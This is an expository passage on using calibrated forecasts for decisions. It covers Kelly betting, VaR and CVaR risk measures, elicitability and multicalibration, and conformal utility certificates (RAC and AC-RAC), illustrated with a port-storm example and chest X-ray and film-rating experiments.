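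By contrast, a bettor who maximises expected wealth stakes everything whenever p is above q, because the expected multiplier, 1 + f(p/q − 1), then keeps rising with f. At q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, expected wealth grows by 20% per bet and reaches 38 times its starting value after 20 bets. But that average comes entirely from the one bettor in about 27,000 who wins all 20 times and has about a million times their starting wealth. All the others have nothing. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the chance of bankruptcy approaches 1 as the bets continue. A Kelly bettor with the typical 12 wins and 8 losses ends with 1.5 times their starting wealth. In the long run, a Kelly bettor overtakes, with probability 1, an otherwise identical bettor who uses any other rule.

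The logarithm matters because each bet multiplies wealth, so changes in log wealth add up across bets. A rule that maximises the expected change in log wealth on each bet therefore also maximises long-run growth. If the forecasts are calibrated, then by the theorem no other rule for turning forecasts into stakes gives a higher average growth rate at a given price.

At the Kelly stake, the two multipliers simplify to p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The change in log wealth is thus the logarithm of the bettor's probability for what happened, minus the logarithm of the market's. The logarithmic score is therefore the proper scoring rule for this decision problem, just as the port's payoffs determined the scoring rule for its decision. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, uses this connection to rank forecasting models by letting them bet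 against each other and comparing their bankrolls. With more than two outcomes and fair odds, a Kelly bettor who thinks calm, gale and hurricane have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% splits their whole wealth between the three in those proportions, whatever those odds are.

For a Kelly bettor, the infinite penalty under the logarithmic score means bankruptcy. A bettor who acts on a forecast of 100% stakes everything, and if the forecast is wrong, has nothing left to bet.

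### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose the bettor pays 0.5 for each contract and believes a forecast of 0.6, but the event happens 52% of the time. The table gives the expected change in log wealth per bet.

| Stake | If the true probability is 0.60 | If it is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (full Kelly) | +0.0201 | −0.0123 |
| 10% (half Kelly) | +0.0150 | −0.0010 |
| 5% (quarter Kelly) | +0.0088 | +0.0008 |

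At a probability of 52%, the event is still underpriced, and a 20% stake earns an average profit of 0.8% of the bettor's wealth per bet. But after 500 bets, a typical full-Kelly bettor has about 0.2% of their starting wealth left. A typical half-Kelly bettor has 60% left, and a typical quarter-Kelly bettor has gained about 45%.

Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give an approximation that explains the pattern. For even odds and a true probability of 0.5 + δ, with δ small, staking a share a produces growth of about

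2aδ − a²/2.

This growth rate is highest at a = 2δ, the Kelly stake, and falls to zero at a = 4δ. Staking half the right amount keeps three quarters of the growth, staking twice as much as is right loses all of it, and staking even more makes wealth shrink. In the example, the right stake is 4%. Full Kelly is five times that, half Kelly is two and a half times, and quarter Kelly is only slightly too large.

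A bettor whose forecast is off by ξ chooses a stake that gives growth of about 2(δ² − ξ²). The lost growth therefore increases with the square of the error, and an error as large as the edge δ reduces growth to about zero. Aldous and Bruss limit this result to probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1.

Calibration doesn't necessarily protect a bettor from this, because the price contains information too. Suppose a forecaster announces 60% many times, and the event happens 60% of the time. On half of these occasions the price is 0.5 and the event happens 52% of the time. On the other half the price is 0.7 and it happens 68% of the time. The forecaster is calibrated, but a bettor who trusts the forecast stakes 20% at the first price, as in the table, and bets far too much against the event at the second. The bettor is in the same position as the harbour master who can see the swell, and needs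 to know how often the event happens given both the forecast and the price.

### Fractional Kelly

The usual correction is to stake a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Half Kelly is popular among gamblers, according to Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on the revised forecast

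λp + (1 − λ)q,

a weighted average of the bettor's probability and the market's. In the example with two prices, λ = 1/5 turns 60% into 52% when the price is 0.5 and into 68% when it is 0.7, so a single fraction corrects both stakes.

A bettor has good reasons to give the price some weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if all traders follow the Kelly rule, the price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and wealth moves towards the better forecasters as if by Bayes' rule. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total logarithmic loss is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, above the best trader's, however many events they bet on. Against fully rational opponents, λ should in theory be zero, since the price would already reflect everything the bettor knows.

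If the market is less perfect than that, the right fraction depends on how noisy the bettor's estimates are. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the formula

λ = s²/(s² + τ²),

where s² is the variance of the true edge from one bet to the next and τ² is the variance of the error in estimating it. For example, suppose true probabilities vary around a price of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the bettor's errors have a standard deviation of 8. Then λ is 16/(16 + 64), or 1/5, and an estimate of 60% means a true probability of 52% on average. Once the errors are as large as the variation in the edge, the best fraction is at most one half, and staking the full Kelly amount on the raw estimate has no positive expected growth.

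Aldous and Bruss report that in preliminary work they found it hard to improve on full Kelly by allowing for the likely error. In their model, however, halving every stake helps considerably when the errors are large. When the standard deviation of the errors equals the true edge, full Kelly achieves 24% of the growth available to someone who knows the probability, and half Kelly achieves 60%. When the errors are very small, half Kelly loses a quarter of the growth with almost no benefit. The right fraction therefore depends on the size of the forecaster's errors, and estimating it requires a record of forecasts, prices and outcomes.

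A fixed fraction also assumes that the forecaster's errors get smaller as the forecast approaches the price. Suppose the forecaster is always 8 percentage points too high. At a price of 0.5, a forecast of 60% again means 52%, and λ = 1/5 is right. But a forecast of 70% means 62%, so the right stake is 24%, while the fixed fraction gives 8%. A forecast of 55% means 47%, so the bettor should bet on the other side. A fixed fraction can't correct this bias, so the forecasts need to be recalibrated. Metel models the uncertainty in each race's estimated probabilities directly. On his horse-racing data, a robust version of the Kelly rule that accounts for this uncertainty had the highest returns of the methods he compared, while betting much less than standard Kelly.

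Half Kelly makes sense for a very noisy raw estimate, but full Kelly already gives the highest growth for a forecast that is calibrated given the price. Bettors who have already corrected their forecasts shouldn't also shrink their stakes by habit. *The Axiomatic Trader* describes this second correction as an error in the safe direction that gives up some growth.

Some people still prefer the smaller stake because full Kelly can lead to large losses along the way, even with perfect probabilities. When the individual bets are small, a full-Kelly bettor has about a 50% chance of losing half their starting wealth at some point, compared with about 12.5% for a half-Kelly bettor. A more strongly curved utility function captures this preference. For example, if the price is 0.5 and a bettor fully trusts a forecast of 0.6, maximising the expected value of −1/wealth means staking 10.1% of their wealth,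 almost exactly the half-Kelly stake of 10%. You therefore can't tell from the size of a bet alone whether the bettor doubts the forecast or dislikes the risk.

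## Value at risk, conditional value at risk and the forecasts they need

A concave utility function makes an agent cautious by changing how much each reward is worth, but the agent still maximises an average. An agent can instead keep its utilities unchanged and replace the average with a risk measure. Risk measures differ in how much weight they give to rare disasters and in what a forecaster must announce before an agent can rely on them.

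### Three measures and three decisions

Value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of an action's utility U (the largest, if there are several), and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of U over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A third measure, the mean-variance score, is the mean of U minus λ times its variance, where λ sets how much the agent dislikes variance. Higher is better for all three. Finance texts usually use losses instead of utilities, which reverses the signs.

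With a 10% storm forecast and α = 20%, the worst fifth of outcomes is half storms and half calm days, so the CVaR of full operation is (0.1 × (−40) + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = −15. The scores below use λ = 0.01.

| Action | Mean | VaR at 20% | CVaR at 20% | Mean − 0.01 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | 5 | 10 | −15 | 2.75 |
| Reduced operation | 4.6 | 6 | −1 | 4.42 |
| Closure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

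A port that maximises VaR runs at full capacity, one that maximises CVaR closes, and one that uses the mean-variance score runs a reduced service.

Full operation has the highest VaR because the probability of a storm is only 10%, so the 20% quantile is the calm-day result of 10. This VaR would still be 10 if the storm loss were 40,000 instead of 40. When the forecast rises above 20%, the VaR drops to −40 for full operation and −8 for reduced operation, so the port closes. The port does not run a reduced service at any forecast.

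Because no action does better in a storm than on a calm day, an action's CVaR here equals its expected utility with the storm probability raised from p to p/α, or to 100% if p is above α. At α = 20%, the port multiplies the forecast by five and best-responds to the result, so it cuts back when the forecast is above about 2% and closes when it is above about 9%. The manager who doubles every forecast is maximising CVaR at a level of 50%. Doubling is right for someone who cares about the average over the worse half of outcomes, but too cautious for someone who only fears the loss of 40. The shortcut would fail for a port that earned money from storms, say by hiring out tugs, since its worst days could be calm ones.

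The level can matter as much as whether VaR or CVaR is used. On a day with a 10% forecast, reduced operation is best under CVaR at the 50% level, but closure is best even under VaR at the 5% level.

The variance penalty has a different weakness. It penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. A free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying 1,000 has a mean of 100 and a variance of 90,000. With λ = 0.01 it scores −800, so the port would refuse it.

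### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four requirements for a risk measure, and called a measure coherent if it meets all of them. For utilities, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if one action does at least as well as another in every outcome, it scores at least as high.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure amount c to every result adds c to the score.
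- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every result by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- **Subadditivity:** two positions held together score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores. The name comes from the version for losses, where the combined risk is at most the sum of the separate risks.

The lottery ticket shows that the mean-variance score isn't monotone. It also violates homogeneity, because doubling every result quadruples the variance.

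VaR meets the first three requirements but not subadditivity. Suppose a company runs two ports at full capacity, each with an independent 10% chance of a storm. The chance of at least one storm is 19%, so the company's VaR at 20% is 20. It then buys a third port like the others, with a VaR of 10. The chance of at least one storm rises to 27%, which is above 20%, so the VaR of all three ports is 10 + 10 − 40 = −20, although the separate VaRs of 20 and 10 add up to 30. If a regulator set limits by VaR, the company could meet them more easily by splitting up, without preventing any storm damage.

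CVaR meets all four requirements. The three ports have a CVaR of −15 each, or −45 in total, while the combined company has a CVaR of about −27. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, note that the Basel Accords, the international banking rules, have replaced VaR with CVaR (called expected shortfall) to calculate how much capital banks need against market risk.

### Choosing from a full forecast

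An agent can optimise any of these measures if the forecaster announces a full distribution F for the outcome and is calibrated, meaning that outcomes follow F on the days when the forecast is F. The proof groups the days by forecast, as the proof for averages does.

Let ρ be any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of an action's utility. On the days with forecast F, an action's utilities have exactly the distribution that the port could have calculated in advance, so their score under ρ equals the calculated score. The action with the highest calculated score therefore also has the highest actual score on those days. Under VaR, CVaR or mean-variance, choosing at random between actions never scores higher than choosing the best of them.

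If the only possible outcomes are storm and no storm, a calibrated probability specifies the full distribution. The scores in the table above therefore describe what would actually happen on days with a 10% forecast.

The guarantee holds separately for each forecast. Limiting risk across all cases together is a separate problem, because the CVaRs of groups of days, unlike their averages, don't combine into an overall CVaR.

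*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) shows that a forecaster can achieve many kinds of calibration for full distributions without assumptions about how outcomes arise. Each day, the forecaster looks for a distribution for which no outcome can push the average error further in the direction it already leans. Such a distribution always exists under mild conditions, and miscalibration after T days shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The forecaster doesn't need to randomise, because the method groups nearby forecasts smoothly instead of treating 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated. But finding the right distribution can be computationally hard, and the faster gradient-based version has weaker guarantees.

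### When the forecaster announces only a risk number

A port that cares about CVaR might ask for only that number. By analogy with ordinary calibration, a forecaster is calibrated for a property such as the CVaR or the variance if, for each value it announces, the pooled outcomes of all cases with that forecast have that CVaR or variance.

Under this definition, even a perfect forecaster can be uncalibrated. Noarov and Roth give an example, which they credit to Jung and colleagues (2021), with two equally common cases. The outcome is certain to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The variance is 0 in both, so a forecaster who knows this announces a variance of 0 every time. But the pooled outcomes are half zeros and half ones, with a variance of 0.25, so the forecaster isn't calibrated. A forecaster who announced 0.25 every time would be calibrated but wrong in both cases.

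Noarov and Roth call a property sensible for calibration if a forecaster who always announces its true value is calibrated, whatever the mix of cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, a property is sensible for calibration if and only if it is elicitable, meaning that some loss function has its lowest expected value when the forecaster announces the true value. The mean is elicitable because it minimises expected squared error.

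If a property is elicitable, pooling two cases that share the value r leaves the property at r. Announcing r minimises the expected loss in each case, and the expected loss in the pooled data is a weighted average of the two, so r minimises that as well. The variance isn't elicitable because pooling two cases with the same variance can change it. The proof of the converse, that a property unchanged by such pooling is elicitable, uses a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues. The theorem requires that outcomes have bounded densities and that the property vary continuously with the distribution.

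VaR passes this test. For a level of 20%, the loss function assigns a penalty of 0.8 for each unit the result is below the announced value and 0.2 for each unit it is above. The expected penalty is lowest when a fifth of the results fall below the announced value.

CVaR is not sensible for calibration, and neither are most other distortion risk measures. These measures change the weights on the outcomes and then take an average. CVaR at 20%, for example, gives the worst fifth of outcomes five times their normal weight and the rest none. Noarov and Roth show that the only distortion risk measures that are sensible for calibration are the mean, the quantiles and two technical variants of quantiles.

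Expectiles, which in general aren't distortion measures, avoid the problem. An expectile is the value at which the average shortfall below it, multiplied by a weight, equals the average gain above it. It is elicitable, and it is coherent if shortfalls count at least as much as gains. With a weight of five, the expectiles on a 10% day are about −7.9 for full operation, 1 for reduced operation and 0 for closure, so the port would run a reduced service. But an expectile is harder to explain than the average of the worst fifth of days.

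### Why CVaR needs a quantile beside it

Suppose again that storm severity y ranges from 0 to 1 and that full operation earns 10 − 50y. On half of the days, a gale of severity 0.5 is certain, so full operation loses 15. On the other half, there is a 10% chance of a full storm, and otherwise the weather is calm. The CVaR of full operation at 20% is −15 on both kinds of day, so a perfect forecaster reports −15 every day.

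In the pooled record, 5% of the results are −40, 50% are −15 and 45% are +10. The worst fifth consists of all the storms and some of the gales, and averages (0.05 × (−40) + 0.15 × (−15))/0.2 = −21.25. The forecaster therefore looks too optimistic. Such errors always go in this direction, because the worst fifth of the pool can include more than a fifth of the results from one kind of day. The port would still choose correctly if it trusted the forecasts, but it couldn't verify them from the record.

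The two kinds of day have different VaRs, −15 for the gales and +10 for the possible storms. A forecaster who announces VaR and CVaR together therefore never groups them. This works in general because of the formula

CVaR(U) = max over v of { v − E[max(v − U, 0)]/α },

where the maximum occurs at v = VaR. On a storm day, v = 10 gives 10 − (0.1 × 50)/0.2 = −15. Once v is fixed, the expression in braces is an ordinary average, and averages that are equal in every case stay equal when the cases are pooled. If a set of cases has the same VaR and the same CVaR, the pooled data therefore has them too.

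The mean and the variance can be forecast together for a similar reason. Once the mean is known, the variance is the average squared distance from it. A port that uses the mean-variance score should therefore ask for both numbers rather than the combined score.

For CVaR, the port can use one pair of forecasts for both actions, because full and reduced operation both do worst on the days with the highest severity. If the average severity over the worst fifth of days is s, the CVaR is 10 − 50s for full operation and 6 − 14s for reduced operation. The forecaster can announce s together with the 80% quantile of severity, and the same pair works for any other user whose utility falls linearly with severity and who uses the same CVaR level.

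### Algorithms and the data they need

Research on calibrating such properties mostly concerns multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a list of groups as well as overall. For the port, the groups might be winter days or days with a heavy swell. Multicalibration rules out the forecaster who always announces a variance of 0.25, since that is wrong within each case. But Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that no forecast of the variance alone can then satisfy both requirements. Calibration within each case requires announcing 0 in both, while calibration over the two together requires that shared announcement to be 0.25.

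Noarov and Roth give an algorithm that corrects VaR and CVaR forecasts in turn. It corrects the VaR forecasts among cases with the same CVaR forecast, then the CVaR forecasts among cases with the same VaR forecast, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. They prove that it stops after a limited number of corrections if the density of outcomes stays between two positive bounds. An outcome that is either storm or no storm doesn't meet this condition, but wave height might.

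For a single elicitable property such as VaR, Noarov and Roth's earlier online method works against any sequence of outcomes, but it isn't computationally efficient, and its total squared calibration error can grow as √T over T rounds. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this growth to about T^(1/3), so halving the average squared error takes about 2.8 times as many rounds instead of 4 times as many. Its method uses a learning algorithm to find the groups with the largest errors instead of checking every group.

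Two papers from 2026 determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples a forecaster needs when the examples come from a fixed distribution. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) covers single properties, and Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues cover sets of properties that depend on one another.

| What the forecaster announces | Examples needed for error ε | Examples needed to halve the error |
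|---|---|---|
| Mean, calibrated overall only | ε^(−2) | 4 times as many |
| Mean, VaR or an expectile, multicalibrated | ε^(−3) | 8 times |
| VaR and CVaR, multicalibrated | ε^(−4) | 16 times |
| Mean, variance and skewness, multicalibrated | ε^(−5) | 32 times |

The first row needs few examples because a forecaster can be calibrated overall by always announcing the long-run average. In the other rows, the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, multicalibrating the mean also takes only about ε^(−2) examples.

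Suppose the forecaster announces k numbers and rounds each to one of Q values. Rounding causes an error of about 1/Q. There are Q^k possible announcements, so with n examples the sampling error is about √(Q^k/n). Setting both errors to ε gives n = (1/ε)^(k+2), so each extra number raises the exponent by one. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

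Forecasting CVaR therefore takes more data than forecasting VaR, but much less than forecasting a full distribution. A distribution over ten levels of severity has nine free numbers, so the same calculation gives ε^(−11), and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many examples. A port that knows it will use CVaR at 20% needs far less data if it asks only for the pair. But if it later changes the level to 10%, it needs a new forecast, whereas a full distribution would work for both levels.

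### What quantile calibration guarantees

Forecasters who announce full distributions often meet only a weaker standard called quantile calibration, which requires that, over all cases together, outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% quantile 10% of the time, and likewise for every other quantile. Distorted forecasters passed this kind of test in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues.

Quantile calibration isn't enough for choosing by CVaR. Suppose the severity always lands in the upper half of the forecast distribution in winter and in the lower half in summer, spread evenly within each half. If the seasons are equally long, the severity falls below each forecast quantile as often as it should over the year. But in winter it exceeds the forecast's 90% point on 20% of days, so a port that calculates CVaR from the forecast underestimates its winter risk.

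Quantile calibration limits how often a loss is far larger than expected. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, consider losses that are never negative and that, for each action, either only rise or only fall as the outcome increases. A stock trader's losses are an example, since buying turns out worse the lower the later price is, and selling turns out worse the higher it is. If the agent best-responds to quantile-calibrated forecasts, the actual loss reaches k times the forecast loss with probability at most 2/k.

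To see why, suppose the expected loss under the forecast is 5. The forecast chance of a loss of 50 or more is then at most 1/10, because a higher chance would push the expected loss above 5. Since the loss only rises or only falls with the outcome, losses that large can occur only in the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution. Quantile calibration means that outcomes land in each of those tenths 10% of the time, so losses of 50 or more occur at most 20% of the time.

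For the port, the limit is 1/k, because every action does at least as badly in a more severe storm and only the top tenth matters. The port's loss is its shortfall from the best possible result of 10, so full operation loses 50y. If the port runs at full capacity only when the expected severity is 0.1 or more, a loss can reach ten times the forecast only if the severity reaches 1, and over all days such losses occur at most 10% of the time. The guarantee limits only how often large losses occur and doesn't show that the port chose the best action.

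It also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a bank uses forecasts of creditworthiness to approve loans. With quantile-calibrated forecasts, at most 25% of approvals go to unqualified customers, as long as applicants resemble the population used for calibration. But if the only applicants are unqualified people whose creditworthiness the bank overestimates, the bank loses money on every loan.

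Zhao and colleagues propose forecasts that are calibrated for each individual. No finite dataset can confirm such calibration for a forecaster that doesn't randomise, so they train neural networks to output partly random distributions, which makes the forecasts somewhat less sharp. In their simulations, a bank did worse with these forecasts when customers applied at random, but better when they applied only if they expected to gain from the bank's mistakes.

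## Guaranteeing a floor on utility with prediction sets and tail limits

Suppose the port's lenders ask it to state, each morning, a result that the day will almost certainly reach. The port must then choose an action together with a floor on its utility, which Kiyani and colleagues call a utility certificate. Write a(X) for the action and ν(X) for the certificate. They require

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

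and among the policies that meet this condition they look for the one with the highest average certificate. With α = 10%, the result may fall short of the certificate on at most one day in ten.

This probability is taken over all days together. A port could demand a stricter guarantee that holds for every observation X separately, and its best certificate would then be the highest VaR that any action offers given X. But finding that value requires knowing the distribution of outcomes for each X, and no method can guarantee coverage for every X from a finite sample without further assumptions. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use a guarantee that holds on average over X.

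### Acting on a prediction set

A prediction set is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. To choose an action, the port can use the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst utility over the outcomes in the set is highest, and that worst utility is also the certificate.

On a day with a 10% storm forecast, a set with 90% coverage can leave out the storm. Full operation then has the highest worst-case utility, so the port operates fully and certifies 10. A set with 95% coverage must include the storm. The worst-case utilities are then −40 for full operation, −8 for reduced operation and 0 for closure, so the port closes and certifies 0. As with VaR, the port switches straight from full operation to closure.

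A port that knows only the prediction sets and their coverage can't guarantee a better result than the max-min rule does. This rule picks the action with the highest worst-case value over the set, and the port gets at least that value whenever the set contains the outcome. Suppose the port uses some other rule, and the worst outcome in the set for its chosen action happens every time. This is consistent with everything the port knows, because the sets still contain the outcome, and the port does no better than the max-min rule's worst case. Kiyani and colleagues use this argument to prove that the max-min rule gives the best guaranteed value for any α below 50%.

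### Why sets lose nothing for this aim

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a port can't get better certificates by using its full forecast directly than by using well-designed prediction sets. This is true even though the forecast includes information that the set leaves out, for instance that the storm has a probability of 10% and not 4%.

For any policy and certificate that meet the condition, each observation has a set of outcomes in which the chosen action earns at least the certificate. The utility earned reaches the certificate exactly when the outcome is in this set, so the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. The chosen action's worst case over the set is at least the certificate, so the max-min action's worst case is too. If a certificate is so high that no outcome reaches it, the set is empty, and we add the single outcome with the highest possible utility. Every policy therefore has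 a max-min counterpart with an average certificate at least as high.

For example, suppose the port runs a reduced service on days with a 10% forecast and certifies 6. Only calm days reach that level, so the set contains only "no storm". The max-min action for this set is full operation, which raises the certificate to 10. Both certificates fail on the same days, but the port now loses 40 on those days instead of 8. The average certificate doesn't reflect this difference.

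### Where to spend the allowance for failure

Because the guarantee is an average, the port can accept a higher chance of failure on some days in return for a lower one on others. The first step in finding the best split is to find the best set for an observation x at a fixed coverage level t. For each action, there is a highest utility that it reaches with probability at least t. The port picks the action for which this utility is largest, and θ(x, t) denotes that largest value. The best set for x contains every outcome in which the chosen action earns at least θ(x, t).

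It remains to choose t for every x. Kiyani and colleagues show that a single number β is enough, which we can think of as a price for coverage. For each x, the best t is the one that maximises

θ(x, t) + βt,

and β has to be set so that average coverage equals 1 − α. The table applies this to the ten days from the start, half with a 20% forecast and half with a 60% forecast, using a price of 30.

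| Forecast | Set | Action | Certificate | Coverage | Certificate + 30 × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No storm | Full operation | 10 | 80% | 34 |
| 20% | Both outcomes | Closure | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| 60% | No storm | Full operation | 10 | 40% | 22 |
| 60% | Both outcomes | Closure | 0 | 100% | 30 |

The port runs at full capacity on the 20% days and closes on the 60% days. Average coverage is 90%, so a price of 30 is right for α = 10%, as is any other price between about 17 and 50. The average certificate is 5. The port actually earns 10 on four days and loses 40 on day 7, so it ends with nothing. Best-responding to the same forecasts earned it 16.

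### Risk-Averse Calibration

In practice the port has only a model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction, introduced by Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s, is a family of methods that turn any model's output into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version scores past cases that the model wasn't trained on. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The method then finds a cutoff such that a fraction of about 1 − α of the scores are at or below it. The set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is at or below the cutoff.

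That recipe ignores utilities. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues, replaces the cutoff on scores with the price β:

1. Use the model's probabilities in place of the true ones to calculate the best set for any case at any β.
2. For the new case, take each possible outcome y in turn and pretend that it is the true one. Add this imagined case to the n past cases.
3. Find the smallest β at which at least 1 − α of the n + 1 sets contain their outcomes.
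4. Keep y if the new case's set at that β contains it.
5. Apply the max-min rule to the outcomes kept, and certify the worst utility of the chosen action.

The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. When the algorithm reaches the true outcome in step 2, the new case is one of n + 1 exchangeable cases, and at least a fraction 1 − α of them have sets that contain their outcomes. The new case's set therefore contains its outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

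The certificates hold as often as promised even if the model is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model leads to low certificates. The guarantee assumes exchangeable cases, so it doesn't apply if the port calibrates on summer days and uses the sets in winter.

### Chest X-rays and film ratings

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public database of chest X-rays in four classes. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. The utilities were as follows.

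| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Further testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

With these utilities, RAC's sets can lose outcomes as the required coverage rises, whereas ordinary conformal sets only gain them. Suppose a patient has a 45% chance of being normal, a 15% chance each of pneumonia and COVID-19, and a 25% chance of lung opacity. For 45% coverage, the best set contains only "normal", and taking no action gives a certificate of 10. For 55% coverage, the best set contains the three illnesses but not "normal", because further testing then guarantees a utility of 7. Adding an illness to the first set instead would give a certificate of at most 4.

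One comparison method best-responded to the classifier's probabilities after a form of decision calibration. Three others applied the max-min rule to conformal sets built from different scores, one of which was designed for that rule. Among the set-based methods, RAC had the highest average utility, and it had the highest average certificate at every α tested. Best-responding had the highest average utility of all the methods, as the theorem about calibrated forecasts would suggest, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. At α = 2%, RAC chose no action for less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best-responding.

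The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Recommending a film that the user would rate y stars had a utility of y − 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. At α = 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer one- and two-star films than best-responding did, and its average utility was 15% lower.

The medical result depends heavily on the utilities, which Kiyani and colleagues generated with ChatGPT as a proof of concept. If a patient is either normal or has COVID-19, best-responding means no action whenever the chance of being normal is above 57%, since an unneeded test lowers utility by 6 and a missed infection lowers it by only 8. Someone alarmed by this threshold may think a missed infection is worse than the table implies. Correcting the utilities would also make best-responding more careful, and would address the objection more directly than a floor would.

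### Coverage for each action

In the ten-day example, storms hit 20% of the days on which the port ran at full capacity, but the port still met its 90% guarantee because the closed days couldn't fail. The failure rate on open days can be much higher. If the forecast chance of a storm were 60% every day, the port would maximise its average certificate by running at full capacity on one day in six. Storms would hit 60% of those days, or 10% of all days, and the port would lose an average of 20 each time it opened.

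Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, raise this objection with surgery as their example. A treatment policy can be safe on average because most patients get a harmless treatment, while the patients sent to surgery face a much higher risk. They require instead that, for every action a,

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a] ≥ 1 − α.

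For prediction sets, the matching condition requires the sets to contain the outcome in at least 1 − α of the cases where the max-min rule selects action a. Decision calibration also groups cases by action, but it concerns averages instead of floors.

Any sets that meet the new condition still give a policy that meets the new guarantee, with the same average certificate, but the converse no longer holds. Suppose the port runs a reduced service on all days with a 20% forecast, and certifies 6 on half of them and −8 on the other half. The certificate of 6 fails on 20% of its days and the certificate of −8 never fails, so 10% fail overall and the port meets the 90% guarantee for reduced operation. Converting this policy into sets gives the days with a certificate of 6 the set "no storm", and the max-min rule switches them to full operation. The other days get both outcomes, and the port closes.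 The full-operation days are now a separate group, and 20% of their certificates fail, which is more than the 10% allowed.

This switching between actions was harmless when the guarantee covered all days together, because it didn't change the total number of failures. Under the stricter guarantee, switching can break the condition for one of the actions, so the best max-min policy may have a lower average certificate than the best policy of any kind. Zhu and colleagues still use sets because sets lead to an algorithm.

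Their algorithm, AC-RAC, has a separate price λ for each action. For each case it picks the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + λ × (t − (1 − α)),

where λ is the price for the action that goes with t. On a 20% day with α = 10%, full operation scores 10 − 0.1λ, which falls below closure's score of 0 once λ exceeds 100. In the ten-day example the port can't find any group of full-operation days with enough coverage, so it closes every day.

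AC-RAC starts with a multiplier of zero for every action and adjusts the multipliers in rounds. In each round, it determines the action for each calibration case and counts how often the sets contain the true outcome for each action. It raises an action's multiplier if coverage is too low and lowers it if coverage is too high. It runs up to 300 rounds in the X-ray test, and repeats the whole procedure for every outcome that the new case might have. The adjustments are designed to minimise a penalty of the same kind as the one that makes quantiles elicitable. The theory covers only a finite list of actions, so a continuous choice such as a dose would have to be divided into levels.

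Zhu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for each action if calibration and future cases are exchangeable. I don't think their proof quite establishes this. It groups cases by the action that the algorithm would select using the prices for the true outcome. The decision-maker doesn't know the true outcome and acts on a final set that combines the results for all possible outcomes, so the action they take can differ from the one used to group the case.

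They repeated the X-ray test with the same utilities and α = 5%. The table shows how often each method chose each action.

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RAC | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| RAC | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Best response | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |

The rate of critical errors fell from 4.0% with RAC to 0.35% with AC-RAC, and the average certificate was slightly lower. AC-RAC was also the only method that chose quarantine. But it chose further testing for more than 90% of patients, and its sets contained an average of 3.4 of the four possible conditions, compared with 3.3 for RAC. With sets this large, the classifier's output often has little influence on the decision.

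In a separate check on one target action, coverage was about 93% with AC-RAC and 87% with RAC, both below the required 95%. AC-RAC's coverage stayed at about 93% when Zhu and colleagues reduced the target's share of the calibration data from 5.3% to 0.1%. In the film test, AC-RAC made far fewer bad recommendations than the other methods, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

Even this guarantee holds only on average over all cases with the same action. If half of the port's full-operation days have a 5% forecast and half have a 15% one, the port can certify a utility of 10 on all of them with α = 10%, although the certificate fails on 15% of the riskier days.

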